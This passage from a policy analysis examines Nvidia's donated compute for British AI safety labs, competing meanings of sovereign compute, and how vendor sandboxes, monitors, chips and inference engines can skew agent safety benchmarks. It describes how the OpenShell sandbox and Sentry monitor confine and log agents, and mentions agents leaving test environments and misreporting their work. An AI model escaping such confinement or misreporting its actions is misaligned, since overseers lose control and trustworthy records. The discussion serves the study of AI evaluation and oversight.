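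Going without the extra computing power also has drawbacks. The official AIRR guidance acknowledges an "acute under-provision" of public computing for AI. Researchers who want to try out a public machine can get up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, equivalent to running four or five GPUs constantly. The summer call offered far more, up to 1.4 million hours for one project, but its priority areas were scientific subjects such as fusion, materials and medicine, and AI safety was not named among them. Alistair Pullen, who runs the British AI company Cosine, told Nvidia that access to Isambard-AI "enables the project, full stop". He was speaking as a grateful user in Nvidia's own publicity, but his point that a lack of machines can hold back skilled people fits the government's account.

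Renting computing power elsewhere is not always easy. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, written in the spring of 2026 when GPUs were scarce, compared renting a large cluster of them to buying drugs. A British team that turned down Nvidia's offer on principle might have waited months for a replacement, which would probably have used Nvidia chips anyway.

Some of these replies conflict. If researchers would have done the same experiments on Nvidia chips anyway, the gift adds almost no dependence, but it also adds little research. The comparison with a purchase also has a weakness. A university can refuse free computing without disrupting its work when the offer is made, but four years later it may have staff, students and half-finished studies that need it.

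The laboratories could still be paying researchers after Nvidia's donated machines have gone, because public funding for BOLD and SOFAIR runs for six years from 2026 and Nvidia has promised five. A student who begins a four-year doctorate in 2029 would almost certainly still be studying when the gift ends. Replacing the gift in full would cost about $50 million a year at Nvidia's valuation. The government's £36 million upgrade at Cambridge cost about the same, $49 million according to W.Media's *UK Gov’t to invest £36 million to increase Cambridge supercomputer’s capacity* (2026), but that was a single payment for a machine that should last for years. Buying would therefore be much cheaper than renting in the long run, provided that somebody orders the machine and secures a building and electricity for it well before the gift ends.

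The state may have enough capacity when the gift runs out. It has promised to increase AIRR's computing power twentyfold by 2030, partly by renting from cloud companies, according to DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute*, and the mixed machine should be in full service before the gift ends. But nobody has reserved a share of either for the work that Nvidia's donation will start. A laboratory that keeps its code portable and budgets early for other machines could carry on without the gift. One that does neither will then depend on Nvidia to renew it, which would give the company leverage over the people testing the safety of its products.

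## What "sovereign compute" means in the British debate

British ministers, cloud companies and Nvidia all describe computing as "sovereign", but they often mean different things by it. The House of Lords Library (2026), in a briefing for a July debate, found little agreement on what digital sovereignty looks like or what it should achieve. Kainos, a Belfast software company that sells to government, says in its article *What does Sovereign AI mean in a UK context?* that few people agree on the meaning of "sovereign AI" either. Whether Nvidia's gift counts as sovereign compute therefore depends on who is using the term.

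### Five meanings

In the simplest sense, compute is sovereign if the machines stand on British soil. Nvidia tends to use the word this way. Its post for London Tech Week described British companies as running on "sovereign AI deployments" and put Isambard-AI, a supercomputer full of Nvidia chips, at the centre of the country's "sovereign compute story". Location matters because British courts have power over a machine in Bristol that they would not have over one in Virginia, and no foreign government can send officers to shut it down.

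Others define sovereign compute by ownership. A British company or public body that owns its machines can decide whom to serve, and no foreign parent company can order it to close the site. But an American group may buy a British company after it signs a contract, unless ministers block the sale under the National Security and Investment Act 2021.

Jurisdiction is a stricter test, because it requires that only British law apply to the machines and the data on them. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from companies under US jurisdiction, even if they store it abroad. In June 2025 Microsoft France's legal director told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never reach American authorities without French consent.

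British ministers have seemed less worried. Ian Murray told Parliament in March 2026 that his department had made no central assessment of what the Act means for government data. He pointed to an official decision that considered American access laws and allows certain transfers of personal data to the US. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), pointed to the same decision in a letter to the Labour MP Chi Onwurah. But it covers only personal data, and a safety laboratory's most sensitive files might contain none, for example if they are recordings of attacks that made an agent misbehave.

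Priority access means the state can use the machines when it needs them, whoever owns them. The UK government's January 2025 response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* described a pilot with a private partner to provide "secure, dedicated public sector computing capacity" in one of the zones where the government helps companies build data centres.

In its strictest sense, sovereign compute means a supply chain in which nobody abroad can cut off chips, spare parts or software updates. The Council for Science and Technology, the government's main science advisers, took a step in this direction with *Building a sovereign AI chip design industry in the UK* (2025), which makes six recommendations on training chip designers, financing their companies and giving them access to infrastructure. But a company that designs advanced chips in Britain still needs a manufacturer, and the leading factories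 are in Taiwan and use Dutch machines. The US doesn't meet this standard either, since Nvidia relies on the same Taiwanese factories.

### Four test cases

The table applies the five meanings to four common arrangements and to Nvidia's gift.

| Arrangement | Location | Ownership | Jurisdiction | Priority access | Supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American company's data centre in Britain | Yes | No | No | Only by contract | No |
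| British cloud company with Nvidia chips | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Only by contract | No |
| British public supercomputer with Intel or AMD chips | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Foreign open model on British-owned machines | Yes | Machines only | Mostly | Depends on the owner | No, but nobody can recall the copy |
| Nvidia's gift | Yes | Unsettled | Unsettled | None announced | No |

An American company's data centre in Britain may offer British customers fast service and a promise to keep their data in the country, but the owner still has to obey American courts. The British government has no special claim on the machines unless it has negotiated one.

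The British cloud company Nscale does better, but it only "mostly" passes the jurisdiction test. This is because American export rules apply to the chips wherever they are, and a British company that does enough business in the US can itself come under American jurisdiction. Nscale has projects in the US, and Nvidia is one of its investors.

Cambridge's public supercomputers use Intel and AMD chips. That gives researchers an alternative if Nvidia raises its prices or runs short of stock, but it would not protect them from an order by the US government, because Intel and AMD are also American companies. The British government can still give urgent work priority on these machines.

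If the French or Chinese developer of an open model fell out with Britain, the copies already on British machines would keep working. But the developer could stop publishing new versions, and those copies would soon be outdated. Nobody in Britain would have chosen the model's training data, either.

All of these arrangements pass the location test and none passes the supply-chain test, so neither test helps much in choosing between them. They differ in ownership, jurisdiction and priority access, all of which Nvidia left open.

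Nvidia's announcement refers to "UK-based" cloud partners, and EconoTimes calls them "UK cloud partners". Either phrase could describe a British company or a foreign one with a British site. Of the partners that Nvidia lists as expanding in Britain, Nscale is British, CoreWeave is American, and Nebius has its headquarters in Amsterdam. If CoreWeave hosts the donated machines, American authorities could demand the researchers' data under the CLOUD Act. That would be harder if the host had no American business. The researchers would probably have used Nvidia chips anyway, so the choice of host may affect British control more than the choice of chip does.

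### The appeals of autumn 2026

Between 21 September and 26 October, Saskia Koopman, who wrote City AM's article about the gift, reported four other warnings that Britain relied too much on foreign AI. This may be why the headline on her article about the gift mentioned "foreign dependence" even though Bandyopadhyay had talked mainly about benchmarks.

The first came from Mike Bracken, who founded the Government Digital Service, led the creation of the GOV.UK website and later co-founded Public Digital, a technology consultancy. Koopman (2026), in *GOV.UK founder warns Britain is 'dangerously dependent' on foreign AI*, quoted him on 21 September as saying that institutions lose sovereignty "one reasonable decision at a time". New official statistics appeared to support him. In June, 35% of British businesses with at least ten employees were using AI, up from about 12% in 2023, but only 12%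 of those using it had developed any of it themselves. Consultancies like Bracken's benefit when organisations worry about losing control of their technology, but he did not ask for public money in the remarks Koopman quoted.

Accepting free computing time is the kind of reasonable decision Bracken described. But his argument applies to almost anything an organisation buys from outside, and it provides no way to tell which offers to refuse.

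On 28 September, an open letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and to Narayan called for more than £20 billion over five years, with spending on computing power, data centres, energy and government procurement. The signatories also asked for a Sovereign AI Capability Plan within 90 days, by 27 December, and a ten-year strategy with cross-party support. They wanted the state to back British models in fields such as defence and cyber security, and to ensure that critical infrastructure does not rely on a single model or stack.

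The British AI company Cosine organised the letter, and according to Koopman the signatories included senior figures from BT, Telefónica Tech, Leonardo, HPE, Kainos and Sopra Steria. Most of them work for companies that could expect to win some of the contracts. Cosine is training a model on Isambard-AI with support from the government's Sovereign AI Fund. BT plans to turn three of its sites into "sovereign" data centres with Nscale, using Nvidia equipment. HPE, which built Isambard-AI, is American, and the parent companies of Telefónica Tech, Leonardo and Sopra Steria are Spanish, Italian and French. The signatories from these companies presumably don't think sovereign AI requires British ownership.

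Nvidia could also benefit from the plan, although it is not among the signatories Koopman named. Spending a large part of £20 billion on AI data centres in the next few years would probably involve buying many Nvidia chips. At the summer's exchange rate, the company's gift is worth about £184 million, less than 1% of what the signatories asked for.

The Council for Science and Technology sent its own advice to Narayan in July, and the letter became public on 19 October. *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'* (Koopman, 2026) takes its headline from the council's warning that Britain might end up buying AI without being able to shape it. The council recommended that the government map the country's AI infrastructure, put one official in charge of coordinating investment, and strengthen skills, research and access to data. It also wanted public services to trial British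 models using time on national supercomputers, and asked ministers to consider an open-source model that the Alan Turing Institute had proposed. The council has no products to sell, though British model developers and the Turing Institute would benefit if ministers followed its advice.

According to EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026), the Council for Science and Technology considers a country sovereign in AI if it has enough influence over the technology to meet its own goals, profit from it and remain resilient under pressure. The council therefore accepts some dependence, and wants the government to decide where. Using donated machines for university research could well be acceptable, as long as a laboratory could finish its work without them.

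On 26 October, two days before the Budget, the trade body UKAI asked the chancellor, John Healey, for substantial funding for a national strategy. Koopman (2026), in *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants*, reported UKAI's fear that Britain would become a "vassal state" of the countries that control AI infrastructure. UKAI's chief executive, Tim Flagg, welcomed the government's schemes but complained that "nothing joins them together". UKAI represents more than 270 AI businesses, many of which would hope to receive some of the money. It cited a recent Google Cloud outage that had affected banks and courts. The outage is good evidence for having a second supplier, but a British supplier's systems can fail too.

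### Who decides, and how much they are spending

Burnham abolished DSIT on 21 July and divided its work among three departments. *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #6* (informationmatters, 2026) noted that DSIT had asked the public only a week earlier whether Britain should have a position on the sovereignty of its own data. Bandyopadhyay's advice that DSIT should set conditions for Nvidia's gift appeared in October, almost three months after the department was abolished.

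Narayan kept the AI brief and was promoted. Computer Weekly described him as a parliamentary under-secretary, the most junior kind of minister, in Keir Starmer's government. On 23 September he signed a letter to a Commons committee, answering a question about AI regulation, as minister of state at the Cabinet Office (Narayan, 2026). He also has a post in the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade and attends Cabinet, according to *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter to him from Onwurah, who chairs the science committee. He would be an obvious person to negotiate the terms of the gift.

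Narayan told a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that AI sovereignty means a state having enough leverage to keep its access to critical inputs and to meet its economic and security goals. He said that to gain this leverage, a state should first obtain enough of the inputs, especially advanced chips, then buy from a variety of suppliers so that it can bargain, and ultimately "build British". By this standard, the gift gives researchers more chips for five years but does nothing to diversify suppliers. It could help to build something British if SOFAIR succeeds in designing AI that needs less powerful hardware.

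In July, Narayan told MPs that the government was investing £1.6 billion in sovereign AI. (UKRI's research strategy, also £1.6 billion, is a separate programme.) Of this, £500 million is for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in young British companies, and £1.1 billion, including private investment, is for the AI Hardware Plan. About two-thirds of the hardware plan is the £750 million mixed supercomputer. The rest includes £120 million for hardware innovation, £80 million for skills, and up to £150 million for a venture fund led by Playground Global, a Californian firm.

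The Treasury added to this in August by opening a competition, described in HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026). Healey's Budget of 28 October then included over £700 million for AI, and *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reports that he promised an approach built on security and sovereignty. Most of the money, about £480 million, goes to security, including the AI Security Institute, biosecurity, cyber defence and a new unit for dealing with rogue agents. The Sovereign AI Fund receives an extra £60 million.

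On the same day, the government published HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), which sets out expectations for companies that build data centres. Its five headings cover electricity bills, local communities, the environment, jobs and Britain's security, and none mentions ownership. Telecompaper's *UK govt announces new Data Centre Covenant* (2026) reports that the government will also support the capacity needed for technological sovereignty.

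One item in the Budget closely resembles Nvidia's gift. The government is spending £100 million on a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic will give it up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Like Nvidia's gift, the credits provide access to technology rather than money, and they are of similar value. But a foreign decision could disrupt the laboratory more easily than it could disrupt researchers using donated chips, as the block on Anthropic's top models in June showed. In HM Treasury's announcement, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), Narayan said that Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas", which leaves room for arrangements that rely on it partly.

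### Building, sharing or spending the money elsewhere

Supporters of domestic capacity argue that foreign investment can leave Britain with data centres but little control. *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), a policy brief from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, asked whether the British approach would let the country influence the AI systems that shape its future, and answered "not yet". In its summary of the brief, the Bennett School (2025) warned of "managed dependence" and called for lasting capacity instead of temporary access to technology. Turobov (2025), in *What does AI sovereignty for the UK involve?*, wanted the government to use public procurement to build that capacity. The gift provides temporary access, so on this view it is useful only if it leaves Britain with some capacity of its own.

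MPs have made similar arguments. In July 2026 the Commons science committee warned that scientists could lose access to foreign AI "at a whim" (Times Higher Education, *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'*, 2026). The business committee complained that the government had never identified which dependencies were unacceptable. Without such a list, ministers have no agreed standard for judging an offer like Nvidia's.

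Others think Britain would do better to work with allies and make itself useful to them. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) called attempts at self-sufficiency "hopeless" and recommended a coalition with the dozens of countries that share Britain's worries. It named the AI Security Institute as a source of international standing "that capital cannot buy". The Tony Blair Institute pointed out that the US and China control more than 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity, and argued that sovereignty means being able to make deliberate choices. It has received large donations from the foundation of Larry Ellison, co-founder of the American cloud company Oracle, which sells to governments.

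Interdependence already exists in the hardware. The conventional processors in Isambard-AI's Nvidia superchips use designs from Arm, a company based in Cambridge. But Arm's majority owner is Japanese, so British ministers could not easily use Arm to pressure Nvidia.

The disagreement is largely about whether an ally would cut Britain off. Matthias Bauer, of the European Centre for International Political Economy, was "highly sceptical" that the Trump administration would suspend digital services in Europe or Britain. But the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to his Microsoft email in 2025 after the US imposed sanctions on him, although Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. The block on Anthropic's models in June was broader and affected Britain even though it is an ally, but it ended within about three weeks. These cases suggest that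 Britain should prepare for short interruptions, and give less support to the idea that it must replace American technology altogether.

A third group would spend less on chips. In a later report, the Tony Blair Institute argued that countries like Britain cannot compete with the US and China in developing frontier models and should instead support open-source models, services and data. Chips also lose value quickly (the previous generation of Nvidia GPUs rents for less than a third of the price of the newest), while trained engineers can move from one generation to the next.

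But skilled people can also move abroad. The Lords science committee observed in November 2025 that Britain has four of the world's top ten universities but only three of the 100 companies that spend the most on research. It warned that the country risked becoming an "incubator economy" whose companies leave as they grow. If companies leave partly because they cannot get enough computing power at home, training more people will not be enough to keep them. But those who think chips are a poor use of British public money have good reason to welcome Nvidia's gift, because it provides the chips and leaves public money for salaries.

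Control may also depend less on who owns the hardware than on who can test the systems running on it. *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance*, published by the technology trade body techUK, says the "decisive question" is whether a country can evaluate a system under real operating conditions. In his April letter, Narayan likewise counted the AI Security Institute's ability to assess risks among the capabilities the government needs. If they are right, slanted benchmarks would be a greater threat to sovereignty than American chips, and the gift could make Britain more sovereign by supporting more tests of agents, provided that British researchers decide what the tests measure.

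### Nvidia's interest and Huang's advice on open models

Nvidia sells to governments and companies that want sovereign AI. In *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors*, Chang (2026) reported that Stanford researchers think such offers from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI often present dependence on American technology as sovereignty. Buyers gain control over where the machines are and which laws apply, but not over the underlying technology.

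In October, with Narayan in the audience, Jensen Huang urged Britain to use open models for its most important work, saying, "You simply cannot afford to outsource that." He also asked how anyone could keep using an opaque agent, in an opaque box, run by an opaque company.

The advice makes sense for safety researchers. A British team that switched from one of Anthropic's models to an open one could look inside it, repeat the same test years later and keep working during a diplomatic dispute. It would learn less about the closed models that many people use, so it would still need some access to those. The large AI companies also argue, as Ingham noted, that open models lack the safety guardrails of their own products.

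The switch could also move work from Nvidia's competitors to Nvidia. Anthropic runs its models partly on chips designed by Google and Amazon, but a British cloud company would most likely rent the team Nvidia GPUs.

The team would also need to choose a model, and the best-known open ones come from Meta, the French company Mistral and Chinese developers. Nvidia makes open models too, called Nemotron, and the London company Doubleword already runs one of them with Nvidia's software. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, it will also own the main website for downloading open models. That would matter less than owning the models, since anyone with a copy can usually share it elsewhere.

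Even so, an open model lets its users choose their hardware, which a closed one does not. A laboratory that took Huang's advice and ran its open model on the AMD machine in Cambridge would depend less on Anthropic and Nvidia, though it would still use American chips.

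## How one company's tools can shape a safety benchmark

Bandyopadhyay's remark that benchmarks may reflect the stack behind them could apply to almost any research programme. It is more relevant here because the planned evaluations include work with Nvidia's OpenShell and Sentry, as Radar Digital reported. It is unclear how large a part the two products will play, and the Times of Oman report mentions neither.

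### What OpenShell and Sentry do

Both products belong to the Open Agent Safety Platform, which Nvidia launched on 28 September 2026. OpenShell runs an agent in a sandbox, and the operator writes a policy that sets what the agent may do from inside it. The isolation works in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to files, memory and the network. The limits therefore do not depend on the agent's compliance.

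Sentry monitors the agent from a separate processor, BlueField-4, which handles a server's network traffic. NVIDIA (2026) described it as an "independent watchdog". In the company's new Vera Rubin systems, all traffic between the agent's machine and the AI model must go through this processor, so Sentry can enforce the policy in real time. Sentry also combines the agent's interactions, its tool use and the policy's decisions into one record.

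Nvidia's engineers justified the design by comparing agents to web pages. They argued that browsers made the web safer by isolating each page in its own sandbox rather than relying on web developers to "promise to be good". They cited recent reports from frontier developers that agents had left their test environments and, in some cases, misreported what they had done.

OpenShell is open source, so anyone can read the code and change it. Nvidia's reference design runs it on its Vera processors, but the operating system can confine a program without inherently needing an Nvidia chip. Sentry requires Nvidia hardware and DOCA, Nvidia's software for programming it. A laboratory that relied on Sentry's records to score agents could not repeat the test on another company's machines, though it might be able to if it used OpenShell alone. Even Isambard-AI lacks the equipment for the full design,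 because its superchips contain the generation of processors before Vera and its network comes from HPE.

The long list of launch partners that Daws reported suggests interest, but a company can join a launch without running any of its agents on the platform. If many partners do adopt it, a slanted benchmark would spread more easily, because a company that already uses OpenShell will find it convenient to judge agents by a test designed for OpenShell.

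### What the tools count as a failure

A sandbox's records clearly show some failures, such as an agent trying to open a file that the policy forbids. Other failures, such as giving the user a confident wrong answer or writing a working program with a subtle security flaw, may not appear there because the agent may not have broken any of the sandbox's rules. Researchers who design a benchmark around these records will have plenty of data on the first kind of failure but will have to collect data on the second separately.

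The records are very useful for catching agents that misreport their own work, which other methods often miss. Such an agent can fool a tester who reads only its final summary. A monitor on separate hardware keeps a record that doesn't depend on the agent's honesty, and researchers can compare it with the summary.

The policy also determines what counts as a violation. The first of the five principles that NVIDIA lists for the platform is "verifiable policy", meaning rules that someone can check. A computer can easily check whether an agent wrote to a folder outside its permitted area, but would have difficulty checking whether the agent misled a customer. A benchmark that counts policy violations will therefore tend to leave out harms like the second. It may also count harmless actions, such as an attempt to read a public web page that the operator forgot to allow.

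Another principle is that an agent should get more authority when people can see its reasoning. This is good for safety because visible reasoning can reveal a bad plan before the agent carries it out. It would also suit open models, whose users can read all of the model's reasoning, better than closed ones whose developers hide part of it. Open models tend to run on Nvidia's chips, so a benchmark built on this principle could be both sensible and good for Nvidia's business. That makes this sort of influence hard to identify from the outside.

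### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Agents A and B each attempt the same 100 office tasks. A logging tool counts a task as a failure if the policy blocked at least one of the agent's actions. Human reviewers then read everything the agents did and count the same failures, plus any task in which an agent did something harmful that the policy permitted, such as emailing a confidential file to the wrong customer. For simplicity, no task contains both kinds of failure, and every blocked action was a real attempt to do harm.

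| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a blocked action | 20 | 8 |
| Tasks with a harmful action that the policy permitted | 4 | 30 |
| Tasks with neither | 76 | 62 |
| **Failures according to the tool** | **20** | **8** |
| **Failures according to the reviewers** | **24** | **38** |

The tool ranks B as the safer agent, while the reviewers prefer A. Every entry in the log is accurate. Agent A often attempts actions that the policy forbids, but the sandbox stops it. Agent B mostly follows the policy and does damage through actions that the policy allows.

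The ranking changes because B had 26 more permitted harms than A (30 − 4), while A had only 12 more blocked attempts than B (20 − 8). If B had done permitted harm in only 10 tasks, the reviewers would have counted 18 failures for B and 24 for A, and would have agreed with the tool.

The tool's score also depends on who wrote the policy. Suppose the operator tightens the rules on email, and the sandbox now blocks 20 of B's 30 harmful messages. B's logged failures rise from 8 to 28, which puts it behind A, even though it attempts the same actions as before and customers are better protected.

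If the reviewers counted only actions that did damage, the gap would be even wider, at 4 tasks against 30. But blocked attempts matter too, because an agent that keeps attempting forbidden actions could be dangerous on a machine without a good sandbox.

Nvidia's products record more than this imaginary tool does. Sentry records the agent's use of tools as well as the policy's decisions, so a reviewer could probably find evidence of B's emails there. But researchers might turn the list of violations, the easy part of the record, into a score and never read the rest.

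### What donated machines make affordable

Nvidia is giving computing time, but people still have to read what an agent did in each run. Suppose a team runs the benchmark's 100 tasks 64 times each to get a stable result for one agent. If each of the 6,400 runs takes half a GPU-hour, the team needs 3,200 GPU-hours, which would cost $9,600 at $3 an hour. The gift could cover that thousands of times over. But if a reviewer needs 15 minutes to read each run, the reading takes 1,600 hours, about a year's work for one person.

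The team could read a sample, or use the donated chips to run another AI model as a reviewer. A model can review thousands of runs overnight, but it makes its own mistakes, so somebody still has to check its work. None of this requires Nvidia to want a particular result, or researchers to use its safety products. Any donor who gives compute without cash makes automatic scoring cheap compared with human judgement. BOLD and SOFAIR are in a better position than most recipients because they have public money for staff.

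### Which models and chips are easy to test

Researchers also tend to test what works with their equipment. An agent uses a tool by writing a request in a set format, which the software running the model has to recognise. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, one model often appeared to stop work early, mostly because it had requested tools in a format that the installed version of Ollama, a free program for running open models, could not read. The benchmark's rules counted these unread requests as failures by the model.

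Another of its rules ended a task the first time a model replied in plain text without calling a tool. A model that had finished the job correctly but wrote a summary instead of calling the "finish" tool got no credit for completing it. The researchers set the rule in advance so they could not adjust it to suit the results, and they published the reasons runs ended to help readers identify these cases.

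Ollama isn't an Nvidia product, so the problem can arise with anyone's software. But a company usually makes sure its tools work with its own models first. If a laboratory built a benchmark around Nvidia's tools, Nvidia's Nemotron models might have fewer failures of this kind than a small developer's model, even if nobody had tried to give Nvidia an advantage.

Chips create a similar convenience. Elsewhere in AI research, *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) looked for studies that reported speed, accuracy, power use and software versions together, and found them "overwhelmingly NVIDIA-centric", with AMD, Intel and Google chips underrepresented.

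Some alternatives are also harder to use. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, generated more than 100,000 variants of 4,000 real models and ran them on five makes of AI hardware. The newer platforms, from Apple's Mac line and Huawei, supported at least 17% fewer operators (the basic calculations that make up a model) than Nvidia. Their outputs also differed from the expected ones more often, in over 5% of cases, and they failed more often when researchers compiled models to run faster. These figures explain why a team in a hurry would rather test on Nvidia, and why a safety problem that appears only on other hardware could go unnoticed. They don't apply to the AMD and Intel chips in Cambridge, the obvious alternatives for British researchers.

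### How chips and software change a model's answers

Researchers who use the same model, tasks and scoring rule can still get different results on different machines because of rounding. A computer stores most numbers only approximately, so the order in which it adds them can affect the total.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show how the order of addition can change a total, using the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. They used BF16, a compact 16-bit format that is common in AI, in which the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just large enough for the total to round up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1 after rounding, and then adding 0.0027 gives 1 again. A GPU splits long sums into parts that it calculates at the same time, and different chips and programs split them differently.

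A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing from candidates that each have a probability. Rounding matters when two candidates have almost equal probabilities. In one example, a model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but when it ran the same question again, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Each choice affects everything the model writes afterwards, so one changed word can change the course of a long chain of reasoning.

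Yuan and colleagues tested four small open models on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. They used 12 set-ups, which combined two types of Nvidia GPU (the L40S and the A100), groups of two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. The batch size is the number of questions the system processes together. The models always chose the most probable token, which should have produced identical answers every time.

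On AIME'24, a mathematics competition, the accuracy of one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. The variation disappeared with FP32, a more precise 32-bit format. On MATH500, another set of mathematics problems, over 90% of the model's answers differed somewhere between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

The 9-point figure is an extreme case. AIME'24 has only 30 questions, so a single answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On MATH500, most of the same model's answers changed in some way, but its accuracy varied by about 1 point because a changed answer can still reach the same result. Yuan and colleagues also tried the usual alternative, in which the model chooses tokens partly at random and researchers average many attempts. Across six set-ups, the model's average AIME'24 score in BF16 varied by 1.7 points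 with 16 attempts per question and by less than 0.4 points with 64.

Agent benchmarks often have few tasks because each one takes a lot of work to build, so they may be closer to the 30-question case. *AGIBenchmark* reports runs on rented machines with two versions of the GPU driver, the software through which the operating system controls the chip. When runs were repeated on the same machine, the sampled pairs matched token for token. Runs on different driver versions diverged even with the same random seed, the starting number that makes a computer's random choices repeatable. The researchers could not work out how much the driver had affected the scores because they had not assigned tasks to machines at random.

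The effect can be larger between chips from different manufacturers. *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (2026) compared an Nvidia GPU with an AMD one. Even with the same model code and settings, fewer than one in ten of the raw scores that an 8-billion-parameter model gave to possible next tokens matched to the last digit. Most differences in the last digit change nothing that a reader would notice, so this figure doesn't show how often an agent would behave differently on AMD chips.

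Nor does a count of changed answers. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) compared three Nvidia GPUs, and counted a problem as divergent if any two of them produced different text from the same seed:

Divergence rate = problems with at least one difference between GPUs ÷ all problems

Two outputs count as divergent if a single token differs, even when both answers are right. A high divergence rate therefore means that researchers can't reproduce a run exactly, but they still have to check whether the scores or rankings change.

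Software may matter more than the chip. An inference engine is the program that loads a model and produces its answers. Popular ones include the open-source vLLM and SGLang, and Nvidia has its own, TensorRT-LLM. In *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), researchers changed only the engine and tested a model on JailbreakBench, which measures how often hostile prompts get a model to produce content it should refuse. The model's vulnerability changed by 8.9 percentage points, which could easily reorder two models on a safety ranking.

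The same researchers repeated their main experiments on Nvidia's L40 and found differences of up to 17.2 points between engines. They concluded that the variation came from software rather than particular chip designs. This is good evidence that the problem isn't limited to one GPU, but testing another Nvidia chip can't show what would happen on AMD's.

*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend* (2026) estimated that the engine itself accounted for about 39% of the variance in scores when each engine ran on its default settings. The other 61% came from random sampling and from differences between the defaults. The engine's share corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points. Individual answers changed more than the overall scores did, because some answers went from right to wrong while others went from wrong to right.

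These experiments leave little doubt that a stack can affect a benchmark's results, but they don't show that Nvidia's stack makes Nvidia's products look safer. Most of the differences appeared between two Nvidia chips or two free programs, and they look like noise that could help or hurt any company. The models whose sizes were given had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. Closed models such as Anthropic's run on machines that their developer chooses, so the testers' own chips don't affect the models' answers.

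The gift could even make British results more reliable. FP32 takes about twice as much memory and time as BF16, which is why many researchers avoid it, and running 64 attempts takes four times as much computing as running 16. A team with plenty of donated GPUs can use FP32 and run 64 attempts. Yuan and colleagues also propose LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and is nearly as consistent.

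### Open code and the Inspect framework

OpenShell is open source, so if its policy format left out an important kind of harm, researchers could see this in the code, add what was missing and publish their version. They could also move the software to other machines. Both would depend on someone having the time to do the work. Publishing Sentry's software would let outsiders examine its rules, but they would still need a BlueField processor to run it as designed.

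Another reply is that every benchmark reflects some tool. The trouble with Ollama in *AGIBenchmark* supports this, and a British-made tool would have quirks too. But Nvidia differs from a volunteer project because it sells safeguards that the benchmarks may compare. If a benchmark accidentally favoured its products, Nvidia could gain sales and would have little reason to look for the cause.

Researchers can instead build on Inspect, a free and open-source framework for testing AI models that AISI released in May 2024. An Inspect test has a set of tasks, a "solver" that determines how the model or agent attempts them, and a "scorer" that marks the results. Researchers can run the same test on models from many developers, including open models on their own machines. METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, has moved its tests to Inspect from its own software.

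Researchers can use Inspect and OpenShell together, since Inspect organises and scores a test while OpenShell confines the agent. Inspect lets researchers choose the sandbox and write a connection to a new one. A team could therefore keep its tasks and scorer in Inspect and use OpenShell as one of several sandboxes. The definition of a failure, which the worked example suggests is the part most worth protecting, would then stay out of Nvidia's software. This arrangement would not remove the effects of chips and inference engines, and the team could still write a poor scorer.

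### How to detect a real bias

If results fail to replicate on another stack, the reason could be bias or ordinary noise. To tell which, researchers first need to know how much the scores change when they repeat the test on the same machines. If an agent's score moves by 3 points between identical runs on Nvidia chips, a 3-point change on AMD chips is not evidence of bias.

They could then run the same agents in OpenShell and in another sandbox, testing each sandbox on both Nvidia and AMD chips. If the ranking changed with the sandbox but not with the chip, OpenShell would be the likely cause. To prove a bias towards Nvidia, researchers would also have to find that Nvidia's own models or safeguards did better in Nvidia's environment than elsewhere, across several benchmarks.

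Safety tests also need a comparison with ordinary questions. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) warns that a changed answer "is not automatically a safety finding", because a model's answers may be generally sensitive to how the system runs it. It proposes testing a set of safety questions and a set of ordinary ones under the same technical change. If a new batch size alters 4% of the answers in both sets, the model is unstable, but not particularly on safety. If it alters 4% of the ordinary answers and 12% of the refusals, mostly towards harmful replies, researchers have found a safety problem.

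None of these comparisons would catch the fault in the worked example. Agent B would send the same confidential files if it ran on AMD chips, and any sandbox with the same policy would allow it. To find the fault, reviewers have to read some of the runs in which the tool recorded nothing wrong. If they took 50 such tasks at random from each agent, they could expect to find about 16 harmful ones for B and two or three for A. Reviewing all 100 tasks at 15 minutes each would take 25 hours.

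## What is known about funders' influence on research

One premise of the claim about standards is that a company's support tends to sway the researchers who receive it, which could happen even if the company gives no orders.

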